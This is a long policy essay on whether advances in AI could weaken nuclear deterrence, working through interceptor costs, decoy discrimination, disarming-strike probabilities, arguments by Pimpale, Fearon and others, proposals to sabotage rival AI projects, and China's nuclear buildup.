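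The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains how the budget office arrived at its number. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles requires 20 within reach, and keeping that many within reach at all times requires 7,800 in orbit. Thin air at that height slows them, so each lasts about five years, and the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades. Cheaper rockets would not reduce the cost much, since launches account for less than 5 percent of it.

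If the number of interceptors grew in proportion to the attack, stopping 100 missiles launched together would take 78,000. Russia or China could overwhelm the 7,800 interceptors with the missiles they have now. However, the budget office judges that its full system, which includes interceptors on the ground, could "fully engage" a small attack by either country, as quoted by Breaking Defense, though it adds that engaging every missile does not mean destroying every one. Retaliation with what remained of an arsenal after a first strike would be such a small attack.

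AI could help these interceptors most by giving them more time. Suppose an interceptor flies at 6 kilometers per second and has 100 seconds to reach a missile. It can cover 600 kilometers. If software confirmed and tracked the launch faster, giving the interceptor another 20 seconds, it could cover 720 kilometers, and the area within its reach would grow by 44 percent. The United States would then need about 5,400 interceptors in orbit instead of 7,800, which would save over $200 billion at the budget office's prices. An extra 20 seconds would help far more here than in warning a president. But the defense would still handle only ten missiles at a time, and people would have almost no time to approve each shot.

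### Telling warheads from decoys

Once the motor stops, the missile can release decoys along with its warheads. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The atmosphere slows the balloon more when they fall back into it, but by then the warhead is perhaps a minute from its target. Until then, a defense has to rely on small differences in how the objects reflect radar, give off heat or tumble. Machine learning is well suited to finding such differences in data from many sensors.

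Suppose ten warheads arrive with 90 decoys, and the defender has 44 interceptors that each work 55 percent of the time. If the defender cannot tell the objects apart and fires at 44 of them at random, seven or eight warheads get through. Now suppose an AI program recognizes 90 percent of the warheads and mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for warheads. It flags nine warheads and nine decoys. The defender can fire two interceptors at each of these 18 objects, and only about three warheads get through.

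The attacker can cancel this gain by adding decoys. With 900 decoys, the same program would flag 90 of them along with nine warheads. That is far more than 44 interceptors can cover, and about eight warheads would get through again. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, although AI might one day make interceptors cheap too. An attacker could also disguise its warheads as decoys.

Training the program is also difficult. The United States can record its own decoys freely, but Russia and China have strong reasons to hide theirs. Winter-Levy suggested that they could even alter their missile tests to mislead a program that learns from them. The program might then perform well in every American test and fail against real Chinese decoys. An opponent that had lost most of its missiles would have fewer decoys left to launch, so AI would probably be more useful against the survivors of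 a first strike than against a full attack.

A state that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could deliver its warheads in other ways. Winter-Levy mentioned Russia's Poseidon torpedo, underwater drones released near ports, and small nuclear weapons smuggled into the enemy's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled its drones into Russia. Missile interceptors would be useless against all of these.

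## Could a state be sure that a disarming strike would work?

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to succeed against silos, launchers, submarines and bombers at almost the same time, and then stop any weapons that survived. Even with a high chance of destroying each target, the attacker can have a low chance of destroying them all. AI could improve that chance, but a leader would also need a reason to trust the estimate of it.

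### Why 95 percent is not enough

If an attack destroys each target with probability s, independently of the others, it destroys all n targets with probability sⁿ. The table applies this to a force of five missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers.

| Success against each target | All 5 submarines | All 100 launchers | Launchers surviving on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% | 10 |
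| 95% | 77% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 0.1 |

If the attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, between two and nine launchers would survive about 93 percent of the time. Even 95 percent is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to detect, identify, track and hit each launcher. If each of those steps works 95 percent of the time, the attack destroys only 81 percent of the launchers. To reach 95 percent overall, each step would have to work 98.7 percent of the time.

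### When one flaw affects every target

In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one program might search for all 100 launchers. Suppose the program works as designed nine times in ten, and the attack then has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher. One time in ten, the program performs poorly because the opponent has changed its camouflage, and the chance falls to 51 percent. The average chance of destroying each launcher is still 95 percent, and an average of five still survive. But the attacker now has about an 81 percent chance of destroying all 100 and a 10 percent chance of leaving about 49.

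The 0.6 percent figure therefore does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible. When results are correlated, most of the risk is that the program has a hidden flaw. Such a flaw is hard to test for, because a trial against 100 launchers under the same netting is closer to one test than to 100.

A weakness that all the defender's weapons share has a similar effect. Noise was one for Soviet submarines, and a radio procedure that all launcher crews follow could also reveal all of them. Variety reduces this risk. If the launchers hid in five different ways, and the attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of having found a way to defeat each, it would have only a 59 percent chance of being able to defeat all five. Keeping both submarines and launchers helps more, because a better way to recognize launcher trucks does not help an attacker find submarines.

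Shared blind spots can also mislead an attacker about how many weapons there are. Suppose two sensors each find 72 launchers, and 65 are on both lists. If the sensors' errors are independent, the total is about 72 × 72 / 65, or 80. The two lists together contain 79, so the attacker would think it was missing only one. But if another 20 launchers were in tunnels that neither sensor could see into, it would be missing 21.

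### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument

*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) argues that AI is unlikely to give a state enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike. The paper considers the three ways to defeat retaliation: destroying the weapons, disabling the command network and intercepting the missiles. Defenders have countermeasures to each, and an attacker could not realistically rehearse the whole operation. Leaders would therefore doubt that a machine had located every weapon.

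The three methods can, however, support each other. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that even a large technological lead would not make a first strike certain enough on its own, but that a strike combined with missile defenses might succeed. If each of the five launchers that survive on average at 95 percent fires one warhead without decoys, the United States could fire at least eight of its 44 interceptors at each warhead. With a 55 percent success rate per interceptor, the chance of stopping all five warheads would be about 99 percent.

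That result is fragile. There is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five submarines also survives. If one survived and fired 12 missiles with one warhead each, about two of the 17 warheads would get through. Decoys, or a fault common to all the interceptors, would let more through.

The premise about countermeasures is stronger, because the defender only has to leave the attacker unsure that a strike would work. Many countermeasures to the search for launchers and submarines are also cheap. But a state has to know that it needs them. Winter-Levy pointed out on 80,000 Hours that rivals would notice a huge network of seabed sensors, but might not notice better software for analyzing data that a state already collects. Countermeasures could also arrive too late if research sped up enough. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine AI speeding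 up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

### What an attacker can rehearse

An attacker can test its missiles, trail submarines in peacetime, and check a program's estimate of a launcher's position against a later photograph. It cannot practice a whole disarming strike, because the preparations would look like those for a real one. Peacetime tracking also does not reveal which decoys, hiding places and radio procedures an opponent is saving for a war.

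After failing to find Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991, the United States brought together 15 intelligence agencies and military commands before the 2003 invasion to map likely launch areas, roads and hiding places. Loss thinks American forces would probably have done better than in 1991, but no Scuds appeared during the campaign, so the preparations were never tested.

The 2026 war with Iran is closer to a real test, and it shows how hard it is even to count the results. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month with the help of the Maven Smart System. According to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers had survived, while Israeli officials, who excluded buried launchers, estimated that about a quarter were still in operation. Later American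 assessments reportedly found that Iran could field up to 70 percent of its prewar mobile launchers, according to *Missing Intelligence* by RUSI, a British defense research institute.

Iran may have dug out, repaired or replaced some launchers between the estimates. A nuclear attacker would need a reliable count within minutes to decide where to aim a second wave.

### Would leaders hesitate?

Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours what would happen if someone told the president that an AI system knew, with 100 percent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Acting on that untested claim would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy also pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. This is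 limited evidence about a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy.

The Iran war is a reason not to count on leaders' caution. RUSI, drawing on American media reports, describes political leaders who played down warnings about the risks because they believed "shock and awe" would prevail. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A mistake in that war did far less harm than a failed nuclear first strike would, so the same leaders might be more careful with nuclear weapons. But they might also trust a targeting system more after using it in thousands of conventional strikes.

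Doubt also matters less to a leader who would accept some retaliation. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation," long part of US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think being able to limit damage makes American threats more credible.

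Fear of an imminent attack could make an imperfect strike look better, and Loss suggests that leaders might then settle for a "good enough" one. Let p be the probability that the opponent will attack if left alone, and let r be the harm from retaliation after a first strike, as a fraction of the harm from being attacked first. Striking first reduces the expected harm to the leader's own country if p is greater than r.

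If harm rises in proportion to the number of warheads, a strike that leaves five of 100 gives an r of 0.05, and a leader who believes there is a 5 percent chance of being attacked has enough reason to strike first. But if five warheads would be half as bad as 100, the leader must believe the chance is above 50 percent. This calculation ignores the people the first strike would kill and any chance of ending the crisis by negotiation. Still, it shows why the two schools can disagree about whether a leader would use the same military capability. Loss notes that American officials discussed a first strike against Soviet nuclear forces during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

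### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will not give commanders a complete picture of an opponent's forces, and may be especially useful for deceiving them. Lin (2025), reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that adding sensors may not help a state find those forces, partly because the data may be wrong, whether from a faulty sensor or a deliberate trick. To decide which data to ignore, a program needs some theory of which sources to trust, and more data of equally doubtful quality cannot supply one.

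The other reason is that each new piece of data has to be fitted together with the rest. If three pictures taken an hour apart each show 20 trucks, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the trucks across all three. Good programs avoid checking these one by one, but no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly.

Lin points out that this limit applies to the worst cases. On most roads, speed and distance would rule out nearly all possible matches, and an approximate answer might be good enough. However, an opponent can create hard cases by bunching similar trucks at intersections. An approximate answer is also more useful for destroying most of an arsenal than for destroying all of it.

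*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) describes "fog of war machines," programs that would plan decoys, false radio traffic and the movements of real forces together. They could use generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by learning from the other. The technique is best known for producing photographs of people who do not exist. It could also produce a false radar signature for a launcher, or help design a scene too confusing for people or machines to interpret.

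A state hiding its launchers has better data than the state searching for them. It can photograph the launchers from every angle and test disguises against its own sensors. The searching state has fewer examples, and some of them may be fakes its opponent planted. But the hiding state usually cannot examine its opponent's classifier, and a pattern that fools one classifier may not fool another.

Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops already train to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI. The training shows that China takes deceiving AI seriously, but not how well the tricks would work in a war. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist advises the US military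 to look for ways to use AI in deception.

Deception can protect weapons without deterring an attack. If an opponent finds 100 perfect decoys and believes they are the whole force, the real launchers are safe, but the opponent may attack because it thinks it can destroy the whole force. To deter an attack, the state hiding its launchers has to let the opponent know that some of what it sees may be false.

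### The case for the seeker

Kallenborn replied to Loss that AI would work alongside other sources of intelligence. That reply also applies to Geist's argument, because a trick that fools one source may not fool the rest. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also argues that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack nuclear forces that rely on mobility.

Decoys are much less effective against an attacker that uses several sources of intelligence. Suppose a decoy has an 80 percent chance of fooling a camera, 50 percent for a radar, 50 percent for a heat sensor and 30 percent for analysts who study its radio traffic. If these chances are independent, the decoy would fool all four only 6 percent of the time. Of 900 decoys, about 54 would remain on the attacker's list.

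But as with two sensors, requiring all four sources to agree would leave some real launchers off the attacker's list. If each source recognizes a real launcher 95 percent of the time, the list would omit about 19 of every 100.

Kallenborn also argues that AI doesn't have to find every target every day, because an attacker could wait for a brief window when it knew where they all were. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of locating each of 100 launchers on any given day would have about an 89 percent chance of locating all of them on at least one day in a year, if each day were independent of the last. That assumption is unrealistic, because a launcher in a deep tunnel might stay hidden for months.

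The attacker would also have to know when it had located every launcher. If it knew that there were exactly 100 launchers and no decoys, it could count the ones it had found. With a few good decoys, a list of 100 might contain 97 launchers and three fakes, leaving three real launchers unlocated.

### What evidence would favor each side?

The most useful evidence would come from exercises in which one team hid real vehicles, another hunted them with AI and several kinds of sensor, and both could change their methods. If the hunters still found more than 99 percent of the vehicles after the hiders had changed their camouflage, decoys and radio procedures, the case that an attacker could find hidden forces would be much stronger. A drop to 50 percent after the hiders adopted a cheap new disguise would favor the hiders. Navies could run similar trials with their own submarines. Even after such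 exercises, an attacker could not be sure how a foreign crew would hide.

In a war, the share of launchers destroyed in the first hour would be better evidence of whether a disarming strike could work than the total destroyed after several weeks. So would an independent count afterward of the launchers the attacker never found. The public evidence from Iran suggests that some launchers would survive, but that is less reassuring for a state with a small arsenal. If a country had 20 nuclear launchers and lost three-quarters of them, it would have five left, few enough for an attacker to hope that missile defenses could stop their missiles.

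## Would a large lead in AI end mutual deterrence?

A large lead in AI would end mutual deterrence only if the leading state could use it to build working satellites, interceptors and submarine-hunting drones before its rival responded. AI has already begun to speed up research, but building factories, launching rockets and running trials would still take years, and a rival could watch much of the work.

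### From cheap engineering to a disarming strike

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. AI would first take over most of the aerospace industry's design, software and compliance work. This would make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the state with the best AI, while its rival kept paying the old prices. The leader could then afford several huge projects at once: radar satellites to find mobile launchers and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If the rival built more missiles to compensate, each missile would cost more to build than the leader would spend to defeat it.

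In a longer essay, Pimpale estimates that this "breakout" would take two to five years after a state gained a sufficient lead, probably in the mid-2030s. Only the United States and China could attempt it. The AI would have to work like a very large staff of engineers who never sleep and share everything they learn, but it would not have to be smarter than people.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter an additional weapon, divided by what the weapon cost the other side. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, so a rival that spends $100 million on missiles forces the defender to spend $1 billion. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.1, and the defender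 can stop the same missiles for $10 million.

This assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. At the 55 percent success rate of today's American interceptors, the defender would need four per missile for a 96 percent chance of a hit, which raises the ratio to 0.4. If the missile also released nine cheap but convincing decoys, the defender would have to fire at ten objects, using 40 interceptors that cost $4 million in total. The ratio would then be 4, despite the hundredfold cut in price.

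The ratio is far worse for interceptors in space, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. Pimpale expects each one to cost about $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch. The table multiplies that $200,000 by three estimates of how many interceptors a defender would need in orbit for each missile the enemy fires from one area at about the same time.

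| Estimate | Interceptors in orbit per missile | Cost of handling one more missile |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 780 | $156 million |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | More than 1,600 | More than $320 million |
| Pimpale | 10,000 | $2 billion |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different missiles. The second is for North Korea's Hwasong-18, and Pimpale's is a round number for illustration. In all three, the defender's cost is enormous compared with a $1 million missile.

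Pimpale intends such a shield only for the missiles that survive a first strike, so the rival's costs also depend on how effective the strike is. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to build 20 more, at a cost of $20 million, for one more to survive. If the strike destroyed 99.9 percent, one more surviving missile would cost the rival $1 billion. Interceptors in space therefore cost less than the missiles needed to offset them only if the first strike destroys almost all of the rival's missiles.

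A superpower might buy them anyway. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, and the American defense budget is more than $800 billion a year. But Pimpale also estimates that those 100,000 could handle ten missiles fired from one place, and a single Chinese missile submarine carries about a dozen.

The case for cheap interceptors on the ground is stronger. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the price of each interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and thinks each could carry tens of small "kill vehicles" that steer into separate warheads. Suppose 320 warheads survive a first strike, and the defender aims eight kill vehicles at each. If each kill vehicle has a 55 percent chance of destroying its target, there is about a 42 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. With 20 kill vehicles per interceptor, the defender would need 128 interceptors, which would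 cost about $400 million, plus $2.7 billion for silos at today's price of $21 million each. If every warhead came with nine decoys that the defender also had to target, the total would be about $31 billion.

This is affordable and is the best support for Pimpale's view that a lead in AI could make missile defense work against a weakened opponent. But as with today's interceptors, a flaw shared by all the kill vehicles could let most of the 320 warheads through.

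### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending goes to office work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent, and administration and sales take 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for building and launching rockets.

If AI eliminated the first two categories of cost, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31 to 51 percent, which is for building and launching. To reduce their total costs to a tenth, they would also have to cut that remainder by 68 to 80 percent.

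Some of that saving is possible, because the cost includes the wages of test engineers and the price of parts that other companies designed. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, spread over a small number of units. A tenfold saving would therefore require AI to transform the suppliers as well as the company that assembles the rocket.

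The gap is wider for interceptors in space. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates imply about $25 million for each of the 30,000 that the United States would need over 20 years, or 125 times Pimpale's figure. Pimpale starts from a 1988 production estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for thousands of small interceptors, and then removes most of the engineering labor. The budget office may rely too heavily on the way the Pentagon buys things now, but Pimpale's starting price is for a weapon that was never mass-produced or put into service.

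### How much research AI does now

In early 2026, Pimpale assumed that AI could complete hour-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability and would manage tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. Later evidence suggests this schedule is too slow. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported in September that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

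Pimpale's argument depends more on the doubling in seven months than on the 46 percent, because the leader's advantage could grow quickly if better AI helps build even better AI.

The same results cast doubt on another of Pimpale's premises, that AI improves at roughly the same rate in most fields. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If success varies that much inside one software company, progress in AI research may not predict progress in rocket engines or sonar. Engineers also eventually have to test a rocket engine by firing it, whereas AI researchers can run most of their experiments on a computer.

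### What stays slow

Speeding up one part of a project can save no more time than that part takes, a principle that engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a weapon takes four years to design and six to build, test and deploy. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years instead of ten, and even instant design would not bring it below six.

Pimpale names production and the pace of launches as the main limits on missile defense. Skilled workers often know how to make a part reliably but haven't written it down, so an AI cannot simply read how they do it. Robots might shorten the production stage, but Pimpale's forecast does not count on them.

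Launch capacity is another limit. At about a ton each, 100,000 interceptors would need 1,000 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tons, or nearly one a day for three years. If each interceptor lasted about five years in orbit, as the budget office expects, replacing them would take another 200 flights a year. Pimpale's estimate of $10 billion for launches assumes that reusable rockets bring the price down to $100 per kilogram. At the current price of about $1,600 per kilogram, the same launches would cost about $160 billion.

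The numbers are larger still at sea, where following submarines could take between 11,000 and 100,000 drones, on Stefanick's assumptions. A factory making ten a day would need three years to build 11,000 and 27 years to build 100,000. Detecting submarines from space would avoid the need for these drones, but it faces physical obstacles that lower costs would not remove.

AI also cannot make an opponent expose its forces more often. If a rival has five missile submarines and each leaves port three times a year, a navy has at most 15 chances a year to record one leaving. Collecting 100 recordings would take almost seven years, however quickly a program could learn from them.

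### How long would the rival have?

Suppose the leader needs T years to build its new forces, the rival is L years behind in AI, and the rival needs D years to build countermeasures once it has caught up with the leader's starting point. The leader then has an advantage for

L + D − T

years, or none at all if the result is negative. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States needed three years and China needed two, China would finish its countermeasures about five months before the United States was ready. With a lead of three years, the United States would have an advantage for two.

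The rival could start some countermeasures without first catching up in AI. Pimpale expects a state to respond to radar satellites by covering remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and fabric, which takes weeks or months. The attacker might then build satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking through the fabric, and the rival might seal the tunnels or switch to electric launchers. Each round costs the rival money. Pimpale thinks the side with better AI would complete each round faster, which is plausible for design but less so for launching satellites.

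Pimpale also admits that nobody could disguise a vast constellation of interceptors. This is a problem for the plan because the attack Pimpale considers most feasible is a surprise in peacetime, before the rival's forces have dispersed. A state that had watched 100,000 interceptors go into orbit would be unlikely to leave its launchers in their garrisons.

Software is the exception, because a better program for analyzing pictures from existing satellites might take only months to introduce and, as Winter-Levy noted on 80,000 Hours, a rival might never notice. A lead in AI could therefore threaten land-based launchers well before it produced a defense against the missiles that survived a first strike.

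### General AI and the nuclear revolution

Many predictions concern AI more powerful than Pimpale's argument requires. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that neither would free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania.

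Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail even if it is weaker. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

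North Korea is good evidence that wealth alone does not enable a country to overcome a small nuclear arsenal. It is weaker evidence about a deliberate effort to disarm a country that has one, because North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, which by itself discourages an attack.

Fearon responds to the technical argument by saying that the weaker side has many options, even without advanced AI. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, hide bombs in the enemy's territory, or keep missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, where foreign navies could not hunt them. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Fearon argues that nobody could rehearse the whole strike, so even a superintelligent AI would lack the data to estimate its chance of success.

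*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives different answers for different countries. The United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and would use the time its arsenal gave it to make that arsenal safer from attack. Russia has far more warheads but little AI of its own, and might fall so far behind economically that it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. The smallest nuclear states would be easiest to disarm. North Korea is evidence against the prediction about Russia, since it has survived for decades with an economy much smaller than its enemies'. The distinction between states that can respond with their own AI and states that cannot is still useful.

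Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether general AI would defeat nuclear arsenals. They note that the weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to networks that an enemy could hack, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be more exposed. They also point out that a leader in AI could gain a great deal even if deterrence held. It could win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides, because nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over one. Fearon similarly expects AI to help states seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear opponent.

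### Facts and judgments

Some of these disagreements are about facts that will become clear with time. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, another contributor, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. OpenAI's results support the earlier date for software but provide little evidence about how long absorption would take. The price of an interceptor and the time needed to cover a road can also be measured.

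Pimpale and Fearon could agree on every figure for satellites and interceptors and still disagree about whether deterrence had ended, because no measurement will show how much risk a leader would accept. Pimpale thinks that a government already at war, or an authoritarian one, might tolerate the loss of a city or two. Fearon thinks there are few circumstances in which leaders would consider a first strike worth the danger, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

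### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI could attack the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that states will do this, and that the threat could keep the peace. They worry about "superweapons" such as sensors that expose every submarine or a missile shield that stops all retaliation. In their view, no great power would let a rival acquire these, so each would sabotage any project that came close, and knowing this would deter them all from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

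Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would begin with spying, then secretly degrade the training of an AI model, then openly attack data centers through their computers or power supply. Missile strikes on data centers would come later, but Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. They argue that the rival could not easily escape the threat by moving its data centers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

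The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is a single event that sensors can detect, while progress in AI is gradual and hard to observe, so a state might act too early or too late. Pimpale notes that running a trained model costs little, so destroying a data center after training would achieve little. Pimpale expects a combination of cyberattacks to delay the leader by several months. That is about as long as the current American lead over China, but short compared with a military build-up of two to five years.

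*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the threat deters only if every important government already believes in it, and that there may always be one that has not understood it. A missile strike could also cause a nuclear false alarm, because warning sensors cannot tell whether a warhead is nuclear. Many American data centers are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so an attack on them could look like an attempt to kill the president. Pimpale, like Hendrycks and colleagues, therefore recommends building important data centers in remote places.

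Sabotage may happen even if it leaves both sides worse off. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not it is sabotaged itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if neither sabotages and 2 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country gains one point by sabotaging either way, so both do it and end up with 2 instead of 3.

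If the same game repeats, and each side responds to sabotage by sabotaging in every later round, restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. A state that believes the next breakthrough will settle the contest for good expects no later rounds, so in this example sabotage is attractive to it even if that belief is wrong.

### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow a different idea from nuclear strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' military uses of AI, so that neither sabotage nor a rival's breakthrough would be a disaster. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes restraint, reassurance and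 resilience instead of threats to attack.

The choice between sabotage and ride-out depends on how long a first-mover's advantage would last. If a rival could gain permanent control within weeks of a breakthrough, resilience would help little. If the rival still had to spend years building satellites and interceptors, a state that had kept its own AI industry intact would have time to respond. The obstacles to rapid production make the second case more likely, at least between the United States and China. Russia has much less AI industry to protect, so it would have to rely on changes to its nuclear forces.

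## How do states react when they fear for their retaliatory forces?

States that feared for their retaliatory forces have built more weapons, hidden them better and prepared to fire them sooner, but no nuclear state has yet reacted by striking another first. A rival can easily mistake these measures for preparations to attack, and AI makes that mistake more likely because outsiders cannot see what a program is for.

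### Why defenses can look like preparations to attack

A state can have defensive reasons to track an enemy's launchers. Tracking gives it strategic warning when the launchers leave their garrisons and, if the enemy attacks, lets it aim its retaliation at the weapons the enemy has not yet fired. A disarming strike would require the same information. Several other improvements can also serve both purposes.

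| Improvement | Defensive use | Use in a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking launchers | Warning, and limiting further attacks | Destroying launchers before they fire |
| Warning satellites | Detecting an attack | Guiding interceptors against the retaliation |
| Missile defense | Protecting leaders and cities | Stopping the missiles that survive |
| Jammers and anti-satellite weapons | Hiding launchers from radar satellites | Blinding the victim's warning satellites |

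The last row of the table already applies to China and the United States. The Department of Defense says China is probably developing jammers against radar satellites, which would help hide its launchers. It also thinks China intends to build missiles that can destroy satellites in any orbit, including the high orbits of American warning satellites. If one of those satellites failed in a crisis, American officers might not know whether China was protecting its launchers or preparing to attack.

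A rival can count interceptors and silos from space but cannot inspect software. A program that locates launchers to provide warning could start passing those locations to missile crews without any visible change. A fast connection would be one clue, because an hour-old position is adequate for warning but nearly useless for hitting a moving launcher. However, states keep those connections secret too.

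*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) also describes how China and the United States each regard their own nuclear strategy as a response to the other's aggression. Chinese analysts usually judge a state's nuclear strategy by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. They think American strategy fails on both counts, partly because of its emphasis on damage limitation. American officials regard damage limitation as common sense and worry more that China is expanding its arsenal without explaining why. Even American scholars' debates about whether their country could disarm an opponent have added to Chinese fears.

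### When would striking first look better?

The earlier rule for when a first strike would reduce a country's expected harm can also show how two states' fears feed each other. If F is the harm from striking first, D is the harm from being struck first and q is the chance of being struck, the rule is

q > F/D

Suppose D is 100. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive, F might be 90, and the leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure of being attacked before striking first. If better tracking and missile defense reduced F to 40, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. Even if the leader has no wish to attack, the enemy now has to worry about what that leader would do in a severe crisis.

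The enemy's fear can then increase the leader's own. Suppose each side starts with a 10 percent fear of attack and adds a fraction k of the other side's fear, because a frightened enemy is more likely to strike. Both fears settle at 0.1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, they settle at 20 percent, which is below both thresholds. If k is 0.8, they settle at 50 percent, which is above the 40 percent threshold but below the 90 percent one. Lower thresholds probably also raise k, since less fear is then enough to make an enemy attack.

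In the model, leaders have only two choices, but in practice they can also wait, disperse their forces or call the enemy. Suppose F is 40 and a leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the enemy has decided to attack. Under the model, striking is the better choice. But suppose waiting one more day would reveal whether the enemy has decided to attack, with a 10 percent risk that the attack comes during that day. That risk adds 10 to the expected loss from waiting, and the 40 percent chance that the leader learns of the plan in time and strikes first adds 16. The total is 26, compared with 40 for striking at once, so waiting is better.

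Leaders also have moral and political reasons not to kill millions of people. If those reasons count as an extra loss of 50, the threshold rises from 40 percent back to 90. Nobody in a real crisis would know q or F nearly this precisely.

### China's build-up

China is changing its nuclear forces faster than any other country. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) estimates that it had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. Since 2020 it has built 320 new silos in three desert fields, and Kristensen and colleagues count another 30 under construction for liquid-fuel missiles. In *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, Reuters journalists Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) found from satellite images that construction around the silo fields is continuing.

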